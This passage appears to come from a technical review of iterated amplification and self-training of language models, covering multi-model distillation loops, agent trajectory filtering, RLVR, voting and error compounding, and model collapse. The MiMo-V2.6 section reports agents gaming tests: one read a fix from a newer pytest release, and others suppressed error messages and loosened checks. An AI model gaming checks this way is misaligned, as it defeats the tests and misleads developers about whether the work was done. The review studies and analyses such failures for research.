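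The results for the two forms of training also fit this reading. Students did 4.67 per cent better on average when two thirds of their examples came from single models instead of the group. Feng and colleagues chose the mixture because a student may be too far behind the group to learn from it directly, and because three models that all copy the same teacher may lose their variety. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison hardly suggests that the group's responses were essential.

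The experiment has no control arm in which each model trains only on its own responses, which could settle the question. Such an arm would have been easy to add, because the mixed form of training already collects those responses. The loop beat other methods by 7.7 per cent on average, but those methods all involve several models that debate, criticise or judge one another.

In the general-purpose pool, the best model improved from 81.69 to 84.26 per cent on MATH, so the average did not rise merely because weak models caught up with strong ones. The number of problems that neither the single models nor the group could solve also fell over the rounds. The models clearly got better at the tests, although a few of these changes would have happened by chance, since the models sampled their responses and might have solved some of the problems on a second attempt.

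### Which scores guided the run

The experiment also relies on outside measurements, because after three rounds Feng and colleagues kept the models and the group that had scored best on development questions. A gain in their main table may therefore come from any round, and the table would not show whether a model improved in the first round and declined in the next two. For a few settings they plot the scores round by round, which is closer to what condition 6 requires. They did not try more than three rounds because of computing costs.

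Some declines are visible despite selection. On MMLU-redux, the score of the group that used logit fusion fell from 73.70 to 27.10 per cent after its members had trained on the group's responses. If this figure is correct, even the best of the later groups was far worse than the first.

The researchers also used scores in training. To train the router, they had a separate reward model rate the three candidate responses to each question, with the highest-rated model as the correct choice. The reward model is outside the group, so the router fails condition 3. The debate comes closer to meeting it, because the researchers didn't use an answer key to choose which responses the students learned from. But the model with the best score on held-back questions wrote the final summary. Merging and logit fusion gave every model equal weight and needed no such scores.

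The claim of statistical significance is weaker than it sounds. For every dataset and pool, at least one combination of group and training method produced a gain that was significant at the 5 per cent level. The specialised pool had eight such combinations. If none of them had any real effect and they were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the test is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Every dataset had a significant result, so the gains as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but this is little evidence about any particular combination.

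Little in the results concerns alignment. In the text, Feng and colleagues name CoCoNot, which tests whether a model refuses the requests it should refuse, as their safety dataset, but their results and list of datasets have TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 56.83 to 67.37 per cent for the router's students. This is a good sign for accuracy, but the test would not reveal a new preference or a greater willingness to cheat. Feng and colleagues also warn that one malicious or compromised model in a group would be a risk. In this design, anything such a model inserted into the shared responses would reach every student in the next round.

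### Keeping the models different

Training on shared responses made the specialised models more alike. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 7.13 to 0.36 points after training on the router's choices. Models with equal scores can still make different mistakes. But when their abilities converge, it matters less which model a router chooses, and a debate has fewer disagreements to resolve.

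Subramaniam and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, try to prevent this. They start with copies of one base model, as iterated amplification does, and let the copies debate. Each copy then trains on different data from the debates, so the copies specialise instead of converging. They report that the group keeps improving for many more rounds than a single model trained on its own outputs. However, the method fails condition 4, because getting the improved system's answers still requires running the whole group.

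Feng and colleagues used multiagent finetuning as one way to combine models in their own cycle. On TableMWP, the group's score rose from 76.0 to 79.2 per cent, while the average single model's rose from 58.9 to 60.8. The single models therefore gained very little of the group's advantage.

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also has agents learn from interacting with one another. It uses reinforcement learning with rewards that come from the interaction, whereas a distillation method would train a model to reproduce the group's answer. Like iterated amplification, it is meant to work without dense outside rewards.

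The workers in iterated amplification share the same weights, so any variety has to come mainly from the tasks they receive. In Branch-Solve-Merge, every call went to the same model but assessed a different criterion, and the student learned from the combined verdict.

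## Self-training on agents' own trajectories

A single language model can also learn from its own work. An agent attempts many tasks, a filter keeps the attempts that succeeded, and developers train the agent on those attempts. The improved agent then tries again. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this procedure, called rejection fine-tuning, as a standard way to train agents. Several teams have run it for more than one round, which few studies of groups of models have done. Its relevance to iterated amplification depends on the filter and on whether the agent learns to shorten its work or only to repeat it.

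### Keeping what worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the loop to teach a model to reason. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. When the answer is wrong, the model sees the correct one as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
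3. The researchers keep all reasoning that ends in the correct answer, and delete the hints.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on this collection and use it in the next round.

The hints let the model learn from questions it never gets right on its own, which the filter would otherwise exclude from the training data. Without hints, the loop stops improving once the model stops solving new questions.

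Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. After one round with hints, its accuracy was 32 per cent. Without hints, it learned in stages and was generally poor at adding numbers of one length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. X learned in a similar order in the 2018 experiment, where it had to learn third powers before it could learn sixth powers. After 16 rounds, GPT-J's arithmetic accuracy was 89.5 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on correct sums without any reasoning.

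The results on school mathematics were much weaker. Accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent after 36 rounds without hints, and the final model had trained on only a quarter of the problems. Hints added another 0.5 per cent of the problems to the training set and barely changed the score. Most of the problems were too hard for this model, and more rounds of the same loop would not have changed that.

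### From answers to actions

An agent's trajectory also contains actions, such as web searches, and their results. *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, 2023) applied the loop to an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching to answer questions that combine several facts. A model ranked the candidate trajectories to select the training data, without using an answer key. The large model scored 70.3 per cent before training, 74.0 after one round and 76.1 after two. The second gain was smaller than the first (2.1 points against 3.7), but the experiment ended there, so it can't show where the gains would have stopped.

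This method comes closer to iterated amplification than most self-training does, because a model judged which data to keep and the trained agent produced the data for the next round. After two rounds, a model with about a hundredth of the parameters did roughly as well as the large model had before training. The smaller model took less compute to run only because of its size, since it still had to reason and search its way through every question.

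In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a phone. The agent looks at screenshots and taps, swipes or types. A program then checks the state of the apps to see whether the agent completed the task. In each round, the team generated new tasks by changing details such as times and quantities in existing templates. They kept the successful trajectories and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. After three rounds, its success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, rose from 37 to 73 per cent.

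Part of this gain may have come from training on trajectories from better models. Models of various sizes from the same family produced the trajectories for the first round, and the agent learned purely from its own only later. The new tasks were also variations on familiar ones, so the result is better evidence of reliability on known types of task than of learning new types.

The gains from later rounds tend to be smaller. *MedAgentGym* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve biomedical problems by writing code. Training on 1,000 of its successful trajectories helped a lot, and two further stages helped less. The researchers suggest that the model had less left to explore as the remaining tasks got harder. But the later stages also used a different method, which trains on pairs of good and bad attempts, and this may partly explain the smaller gains.

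*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained agents that listen and speak while they think, using two rounds of self-training, and kept the model from the first round. The models from both rounds outperformed the starting model in a larger evaluation, but the first-round model did best when the agent had to respond while the user was still talking.

| Study | Filter | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, addition | Known answer | 16 | 89.5% at the end |
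| Zelikman and colleagues, school mathematics without hints | Known answer | 36 | 3.1% to 10.1% |
| Aksitov | A model's own ranking | 2 | 70.3% to 74.0% to 76.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Program that inspects the apps | 3 | 37% to 73% |
| *MedAgentGym* | Scores from a verifier | 3 stages | Large gain, then smaller ones |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | Fixed rules | 2 | Team kept the first round's model |

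### Repeating the work or shortening it

In the usual form of self-training, the model learns to reproduce the whole successful trajectory, much as OPPO's model learned to reproduce a group's whole exchange. If the agent took 20 steps to add an appointment to a calendar, the model learns to take those 20 steps again. It becomes more likely to finish the task, but each attempt takes about as much compute as before. Self-training therefore doesn't meet condition 4, which requires the student to answer with less compute, unless the developers remove part of each trajectory or favour short ones.

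Distillation could remove the deliberation between an agent's actions and the detours through the wrong menus, but not the actions that the task requires. A model that has learned to add appointments, for example, still has to tap the screen to enter one in the calendar. A full test on agents' tasks would have to count deliberation and detours separately from the required actions.

In a second stage of training, Lin and colleagues used the shortest successful attempt at a task to correct the failed ones. Suppose two attempts reach the same screen. One opens the search field and succeeds, while the other scrolls through a list until it runs out of steps. A program detects that the screenshots match and that the attempts then diverge. The model then trains to open the search field at that screen, with the failed attempt's history as context. This stage raised the success rate to 81.0 per cent.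 The method should also favour shorter routes, although its main purpose was to identify the step that went wrong.

A filter can target length directly. At one stage, the agent in *Never Stop Thinking* spoke a median of 114 words before the user had finished talking, mostly repeating clarifying questions. The filter then rejected any trajectory with too much speech before the final answer, even if the answer was correct. It also required at least two tool calls on questions that needed several steps, presumably to keep the agent from saving words by guessing.

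Training can also make a model's reasoning longer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that reasons about images and the physical world. The developers first improved the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, then had it write long chains of reasoning for questions taken from direct-answer examples. They filtered these chains, trained a fresh model on them, and began another stage of reinforcement learning from there. This resembles the amplification cycle because one model's slow work becomes the next model's starting point. But the new model learns to reason at length where the original data had only a short answer, which is the reverse of distillation as Christiano and colleagues meant it.

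### What the filter adds

Without a filter, self-training has no direction. If a model trains on a fair sample of its own outputs, the expected change to its weights is zero:

E[∇ log π(τ | q)] = 0

The average is over trajectories τ that the model produces for a task q, and π(τ | q) is the probability the model gives to each. Individual samples change the weights, but these changes average to zero. The filter alters this average by keeping some trajectories out of the training data. In iterated amplification, the model would instead change because the group's answer differs from a single copy's.

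The share of good examples after filtering is

p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the agent's success rate, t the share of successes that the filter keeps, and f the share of failures that it wrongly keeps. Take an agent that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. With a perfect check, f is 0 and every training example is a success. If the agent judges its own work, and keeps 90 per cent of its successes and 30 per cent of its failures, two thirds of the examples are successes. That is still a clear improvement. But if its failures look as convincing to it as its successes, t and f are equal and the share stays at 40 per cent. Shared errors are of this kind, because the model that made the mistake also sees nothing wrong with it.

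A run with an external check therefore tests search plus verification. The agent finds something that works by trying repeatedly, and the check identifies it. When the model filters its own attempts instead, any improvement has to come from the model being better at judging than at doing. This is closer to what iterated amplification requires, though the task is still not divided among workers.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) shows how much filtering can affect the results. The researchers trained GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories for 1,181 tasks, with and without the filter. The original model averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.421 after training with the filter and 0.205 after training without it. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in real software, the trained model scored 0.618 with the filter and 0.090 without it.

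The filter thus prevented a large loss but added only a small gain. The size of the loss is surprising, because training a model on a fair sample of its own outputs should leave it roughly unchanged. Perhaps the long trajectories in the training data differed too much from how the model normally works on the benchmarks, or many of them broke off in a state that taught it bad habits. A full test needs a control arm in which the model trains on a single copy's answers, which should do little harm. The unfiltered version is a weak substitute for that control because it did so much harm.

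A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues used a common-sense test with five options per question, so a model that guessed would be right one time in five, and the filter would keep the reasoning that came with those guesses. The model sometimes justified its choice by saying that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it, without explaining why the option had it. Drawing more varied samples made poor reasoning more common, and in arithmetic the written steps became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

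One remedy is to judge the steps as well as the outcome. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a language model as a critic to mark which steps are worth training on. Training this way did better on SWE-bench Verified than training on every successful trajectory whole. The result shows that a model's judgement can improve on a test alone, but not how well that judgement would work without a test. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also uses a critic to reject poor reasoning, and favours questions on which the remaining attempts agree.

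A direct comparison would train the same agent twice on the same tasks, filtering its outputs with a test in one run and with the agent's own judgement in the other. The difference in performance between the two runs after each round would measure how much of the progress comes from the external test. None of these studies made this comparison. Zelikman and colleagues came close by suggesting that the majority answer from several attempts could replace the answer key, which would let the loop run on questions without known answers.

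### Whether reasoning models already run the cycle

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, often abbreviated RLVR, is a close relative of this loop. A model writes a long chain of reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful chains more likely. Zelikman and colleagues showed the connection. For a question x with the correct answer y, reasoning r and the model's answer ŷ, the gradient of the expected reward is

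∇J = E[1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)]

The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it acts as the filter. Most current methods also use failures, by comparing attempts at the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, much as in the loop without hints.

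People disagree about whether this is iterated amplification. On one view it is, because a reasoning model's long chain of thought is the amplification, and training the model to reach the same result faster is the distillation. The next chain of thought then starts from a better model and can get further. Someone replying to a question by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, made roughly this case and argued that much of the recent progress comes from this process.

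Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described the full version in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers would take a model such as GPT-4o, let it call itself a vast number of times to reason towards an answer, and train a new model to give that answer without the hidden steps. If this worked, the new model would be more capable without using more compute per question, and they could repeat the process. Ord stressed that it might not work, because progress might level off quickly, each new model might need many more parameters to absorb what the previous one worked out, or each round might take too long. He also pointed out that a company could make a lot of progress this way before anyone outside knew, because outsiders usually see a model only once it is released.

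Ord's later comparisons of OpenAI's reasoning models offer some support for the view that training shortens thought. He estimates that o1 would have needed about three times as many tokens to match its successor o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5, though the models may have differed in other ways too. But he also found that most of the gain from ordinary models to reasoning models came from learning to make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. Training also improved performance at a fixed length, but by less.

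According to Wei Dai, language models have learned from nearly everything people have written, yet still seem too weak at reasoning for amplification alone to raise their abilities very far. He suggested that this may be why laboratories rely on checkable rewards, and asked whether the problem lies with current models, the human reasoning they imitate, or reasoning itself.

The most serious version of this view is that thinking longer can draw out what a model's information implies but can't supply information the model lacks. An experiment also often takes less effort than a long deduction. A unit test or a proof checker gives the model information after every attempt that it could not reliably have produced itself. If models need this correction to keep improving, they would stop improving without it, however cleverly the copies divided the work. There would then also be a limit to what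 HCH, the unlimited team of human copies that iterated amplification aims to imitate, could do.

The laboratories' choice is weak evidence for this, however, because checkable rewards work well in mathematics and programming, and a company has good reason to use them there even if amplification would also work. Using checks is also compatible with the other view, since a model can learn to reach its answers faster while a check decides which answers it learns from. The two sides disagree more about whether training would keep working without the check than about what it does to a chain of thought.

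If training shortens thought, a model should answer more questions correctly within the same number of tokens after each round, including new kinds of question. To test whether the check is essential, researchers could replace it with the model's own judgement and keep everything else the same. If scores still rose for several rounds, Wei Dai's worry would look much less serious. If they levelled off while scores in the run with the check kept rising, he would probably be right, at least about present models.

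### Tests, graders and cheating in MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models are a current example of developers supplementing checkable rewards with a model's judgement. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories. Roughly two thirds of the tasks involved programming. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent during the training run.

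Tests decide whether a program works, but they don't distinguish a careful solution from a clumsy one that also passes. For some of the easier programming tasks, the developers therefore multiply the test result by two scores from a grader:

R = R(test) × S(solution) × S(behaviour)

A solution that passes and scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for how the agent worked gets a reward of 0.4. A solution that fails gets a reward of 0, however good it looks.

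On most other programming tasks, a grader compares all the attempts and ranks those that passed. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, each with a weight of 0.75, and the grader halves the weights of the two worse ones. The method then scales up all four weights so that they again total 3, which gives 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The failed attempts keep their negative weights, so the model still learns to avoid them, but it learns most from the best of the passing solutions.

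In a smaller trial, agents without the grader took more and more turns and increasingly hit the length limit. They also tended to suppress error messages, loosen checks and add code for cases that might never arise, all of which can help a program pass tests while making it worse. With the grader, the agents made smaller, more precise changes. The tests alone had not captured what the developers wanted, so they added a model's judgement. On some office tasks, the grader was an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6, which brings the source of the goal closer to that in iterated amplification.

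The developers also had to deal with reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In one case, an agent had to repair a fault in pytest, a Python testing tool. It installed a newer release, in which the fault was already fixed, and read the solution there. The developers took several measures:

- Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples in which it notices such a plan and corrects it.
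- They removed leftover solutions from the tasks and restricted network access.
- A separate "hack agent" looked for ways to cheat, and they closed the gaps and repeated the search until it found no more.
- During training, they audited trajectories, and the grader set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero.

Confirmed hacking stayed below 2 per cent of trajectories throughout the run, which is encouraging, but this counts only detected cheating. If the figure refers to whole batches, 2 per cent would still be about 500 trajectories per step. Removing the reward for cheating also teaches the model to avoid the kinds that the grader detects, and could leave it with others that the grader misses. A low rate of detected cheating therefore doesn't show whether the model is still disposed to cheat. Similarly, a filter for success can let through a loss of safety that doesn't affect the task.

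MiMo-V2.6's record fits Ord's description but does not settle the dispute about reasoning models. Scores and token use generally rose together, even though a penalty discouraged successful attempts that were much longer than others at the same task. After reinforcement learning, the developers added a distillation stage in which specialised teachers guided a single student token by token. This combined skills from several models but did not train the student to do without the long process.

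## Whether errors shrink or grow over rounds

MiMo-V2.6 was trained with tests and graders to keep out faulty work. Iterated amplification has no tests to rely on, so the group has to remove mistakes faster than training adds them. Whether it can do so depends on the kind of mistake.

A random slip is a mistake that a copy makes on one attempt and would probably avoid on the next, such as dropping a digit in a long sum. A shared error is one that all copies make. If a model is wrong about why coffee tastes watery, ten copies will give the same bad advice. Coverage errors occur on inputs that training never reached, like the large rings of stones that KataGo misjudged. Copies often share these errors because they had the same training, but training on such inputs can reduce them.

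### Dividing a question multiplies slips

Suppose every question at a new depth needs two correct answers from the depth below, and distillation loses 1 per cent of the accuracy each time. If a(d) is the model's accuracy at depth d, then

a(d+1) = 0.99 × a(d)²

Accuracy starts at a(1) = 0.99 and falls to 0.97, 0.93, 0.86, 0.73 and then 0.53 at depth six. An answer at depth six depends on a tree of 63 answers, each with a 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, and 0.99 to the power of 63 is 0.53. At depth seven, accuracy is 0.28.

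A more accurate model only delays the problem, because each added level of depth doubles the size of the tree. If the model introduced one mistake in 10,000 answers instead of one in 100, accuracy would drop below half at depth 13 instead of depth 7.

Errors can grow less in real training than in this calculation, which assumes that nothing repairs them. In the 2018 experiment, X kept practising the easier levels while it learned the harder ones, which could repair some of the loss. Students can also be more reliable than the group that taught them when the group's errors follow no pattern, as in Möhn's small experiment.

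### What a vote can remove

Now suppose three copies answer the same question and the majority decides. If each copy is wrong at the rate e and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong at the rate e³, and exactly two are wrong at the rate 3e²(1 − e). In total, the majority is wrong at the rate

3e² − 2e³

If a model's error rate is e = 0.10 and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If distillation adds 2 percentage points, the next model is wrong 4.8 per cent of the time, and the next round of voting starts from that rate.

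The result changes if the copies share errors. Suppose they all give the same wrong answer to 5 per cent of questions and behave as before on the rest.

| After round | Error rate, independent mistakes | Error rate, shared error on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Many | 2.1% | 7.0% |

Voting never removes the shared 5 per cent of errors, however many copies take part. Shared errors make up about a third of all errors at the start and more than two thirds at the end, so each round leaves fewer errors that voting can correct.

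Many questions lie between these extremes. If a copy gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65 per cent of the time. If a student reproduces the group's error rate and the cycle repeats, the rate climbs to 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent. If a copy starts out wrong 40 per cent of the time, the error rate falls towards zero just as quickly. Repeated voting therefore settles each question on the model's most common answer. This helps on average if the model is usually right, but it also makes permanent some mistakes that the model used to make only some of the time.

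*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of this limit. With unlimited voters, the majority's error rate equals the share of cases in which something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

### The condition for net correction

In general, if A(e) is the group's error rate when its workers are wrong at the rate e, and distillation adds d, then

e(t+1) = A(e(t)) + d

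A round lowers the error rate only if

e − A(e) > d

This is Nguyen's condition in terms of errors. Amplification must remove more errors than distillation adds. In the voting example, the first vote removes 7.2 points and distillation adds 2. At an error rate of 2.1 per cent, the vote removes only 2 points, so progress stops. When a question needs two correct answers, A(e) is roughly 2e, and the left side of the condition is negative. Distillation could then help only if it corrected mistakes, making d negative.

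Discussion can also make A(e) larger than e. This happened in all ten groups that Wynn and colleagues tested on common-sense questions, although some differences were small.

Voting can keep errors from compounding when questions are divided. Suppose three groups each divide the question in two and then vote on the answer, which takes six calls to the worker instead of two. If workers start with an error rate of 1 per cent and each distillation adds 1 point, the error rate settles near 1.2 per cent as depth increases. Without the vote, almost half the answers at depth six would be wrong.

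This balance is fragile. If each distillation adds 3 points instead, the error rate is about 6 per cent after five rounds and 15 per cent after ten, then jumps to 64 per cent by round 13. An experiment that stopped after five rounds would show only a slow rise in errors. This is a reason to measure A(e) and d separately in each round, as well as the student's score.

### Reliability amplification

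In 2016 Christiano pointed out that a group that depends on every member is less reliable than any one of them, and that repeating the process could make failure almost certain. He proposed a separate step, reliability amplification, to reduce the chance of failure before the next round increases it again. By failure he meant mainly a copy ceasing to act in the user's interest, which is worse than an ordinary wrong answer.

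In his simplest version, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. The chance of two or more bad copies is about 3ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The chance of exactly one is about 3ε. If the system then chose a proposal at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be about ε.

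The scheme therefore depends on good copies recognising good proposals more often than chance. If ε is 1 per cent, the chance that one of the three copies is bad is roughly 3 per cent. If the other two reject its proposal nine times out of ten, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.3 per cent.

Reliability amplification reduces capability, because copies that criticise one another have less time for the task. Christiano hoped that several rounds of ordinary amplification would more than make up for the loss. If reliability amplification reduces the failure rate from ε to something like ε², and the ordinary rounds only multiply it by a constant, then both reliability and capability can increase when ε is small enough. He considered this plausible but uncertain, and thought that if it did not work, cascading failures could make the whole approach fail.

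Christiano also described cases in which the scheme would fail. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. On a long task, the copies have to agree on the plan as well as the next action. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also introduce a flaw they don't notice. The scheme also assumes that failure is unlikely on any particular input. If a copy usually fails on an input, voting makes failure more likely, and Christiano treated that as a separate problem called security amplification.

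### A million steps without an error

Voting works very well when almost all mistakes are slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh instance of GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the current position, the last move and a written strategy.

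For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and k = 3, the wrong move wins about one vote in a billion, so the whole solution has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an error. Without voting, a complete solution would be practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

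The errors were not independent. The first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers often meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so the system discarded them instead of trying to repair them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong.

The result shows that errors need not build up in a long chain of work. But the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, which left the model little room for a shared misunderstanding. They also did no training, so *d* was zero.

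### When errors run away

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* adds the training step. A model with 14 million parameters learned from correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It then answered 17-digit sums, trained on those answers, and repeated the process with one more digit each round. It reached 100 digits with near-perfect accuracy without filtering its answers.

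Without filtering, accuracy fell on harder tasks. It began to fall after a few rounds when the researchers wrote sums in the usual order. In multiplication, the model had learned from correct examples with up to five digits in each number. After seven rounds of unfiltered self-training, it got only 13.7 per cent of six-digit by six-digit problems right. In what the researchers call an error avalanche, mistakes in one round's answers weakened the next model, which then produced worse answers for its successor to train on.

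The researchers also inserted mistakes into the training data on purpose. The model tolerated them up to a point, beyond which its accuracy crashed. Mistakes like the model's own, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random numbers. The model could tolerate more mistakes after 20 rounds than after five.

Two simple filters kept errors from building up over the rounds. Wrong answers were often too short, so one filter dropped answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, a model that started with 10-digit sums was still above 98 per cent accuracy on ordinary addition of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. The other filter kept an answer only if at least four of five separately trained models agreed on it. For five-digit by six-digit multiplication, this raised the share of correct training answers from 31 to 93.3 per cent. By round 31, models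 trained with both filters could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. On mazes, filtering by agreement worked about as well as using a program to check each path.

This is the best evidence so far that a cycle can keep its errors under control without an external check. But controlling errors was easier here because the vote was among separately trained models, not copies of one, and because the correct answers to the easy problems stayed in the training data throughout.

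Some mistakes also became permanent. After a model trained on its own wrong answers to some 19-digit sums, its accuracy on those sums fell in later rounds. It still improved on longer sums, apparently because it treated the wrong examples as exceptions. A good overall score can therefore hide mistakes that repeated training has reinforced.

### How alike the mistakes are

Language models' mistakes are more alike than the voting formula assumes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had little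 else in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but counting votes could not reveal which one.

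A standard formula converts the similarity into a number of independent votes:

N(eff) = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, unlimited attempts would be worth no more than 3.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

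The error that remains after majority voting can be large. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates it for a vote among infinitely many agents, each right 80 per cent of the time, using correlations measured between different families of models. The majority would still make between 21 and 90 per cent as many errors as a single agent, so the error rate would fall from 20 per cent to somewhere between 4 and 18 per cent.

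All the voters in iterated amplification are copies of the same model, which should make the problem worse. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that telling each copy to use a different approach did not help in mathematics. Dividing the question into subquestions may help more. If a model misjudges a whole transit plan but estimates its costs and passenger numbers correctly, asking about these separately can avoid the mistake. But if the mistake is in the cost estimate itself, the copy that answers that subquestion will make it too.

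### Training a model to agree with itself

Several teams have trained models on their own majority answers for longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They used reinforcement learning to reward the attempts that matched the most common answer, without telling the model whether that answer was right.

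At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself worked about as well as training with the true answers. At its best, the model scored roughly double its starting score on tests it had not trained on. But with one large set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with the true answers kept improving it gradually. The reward jumped at the same time as the collapse, because the model had learned to agree with itself by giving nearly the same final answer to every problem.

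*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained this way on science questions. Asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a certain solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Much the same happened to the question with a 60 per cent error rate. Answering 0 to everything goes a step further, because the model changes what the majority answer is.

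Plain distillation seems less likely to end that way, because the student copies answers the group has already given and isn't rewarded for making agreement easier. It can still reinforce a common mistake, and filtering the questions by agreement brings back some of the pressure toward agreement.

The model's starting accuracy also matters. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), self-training on logic puzzles raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31.2 per cent relative to its starting score. The researchers estimate that a model needs to solve about 30 per cent of these puzzles before its own judgement supplies more signal than noise.

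Errors can also shrink over rounds. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts with some labelled problems. The answers the model produced for its own training became more accurate over three rounds, though three rounds may be too few to reveal a later decline. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that self-generated training signals usually help at first, but the gains level off below those from training on true answers.

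### Cases that disappear from training

Coverage errors can grow because later rounds use a narrower range of examples. Researchers first studied this in models trained repeatedly on text or images from their predecessors. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) were among those who warned of model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Suppose one example in 1,000 concerns a rare case, and each model trains on 1,000 samples from the previous one. The samples will miss the case about 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained without it can't easily pass it on.

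The outcome depends on whether new data replace the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that test error kept growing when each generation trained only on its predecessor's outputs, but that collapse did not occur when generated data accumulated alongside the original data. If every batch is the same size, real examples make up a tenth of the collection after nine rounds but never disappear. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), though, the large share of generated data still leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

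These studies measure what is lost in repeated training when no group improves the answers between rounds. They give reason to worry about *d*, but they don't measure how much error amplification could remove. It is unclear what would count as real data in iterated amplification. People can supply correct answers to small pieces of a task, and developers could keep these in every round. But the only old answers to the hardest questions come from earlier, weaker groups, so keeping those answers also keeps their mistakes. In the 2018 experiment, the model did not collapse even though new answers replaced old ones, but correct answers to the simplest subquestions kept entering the system.

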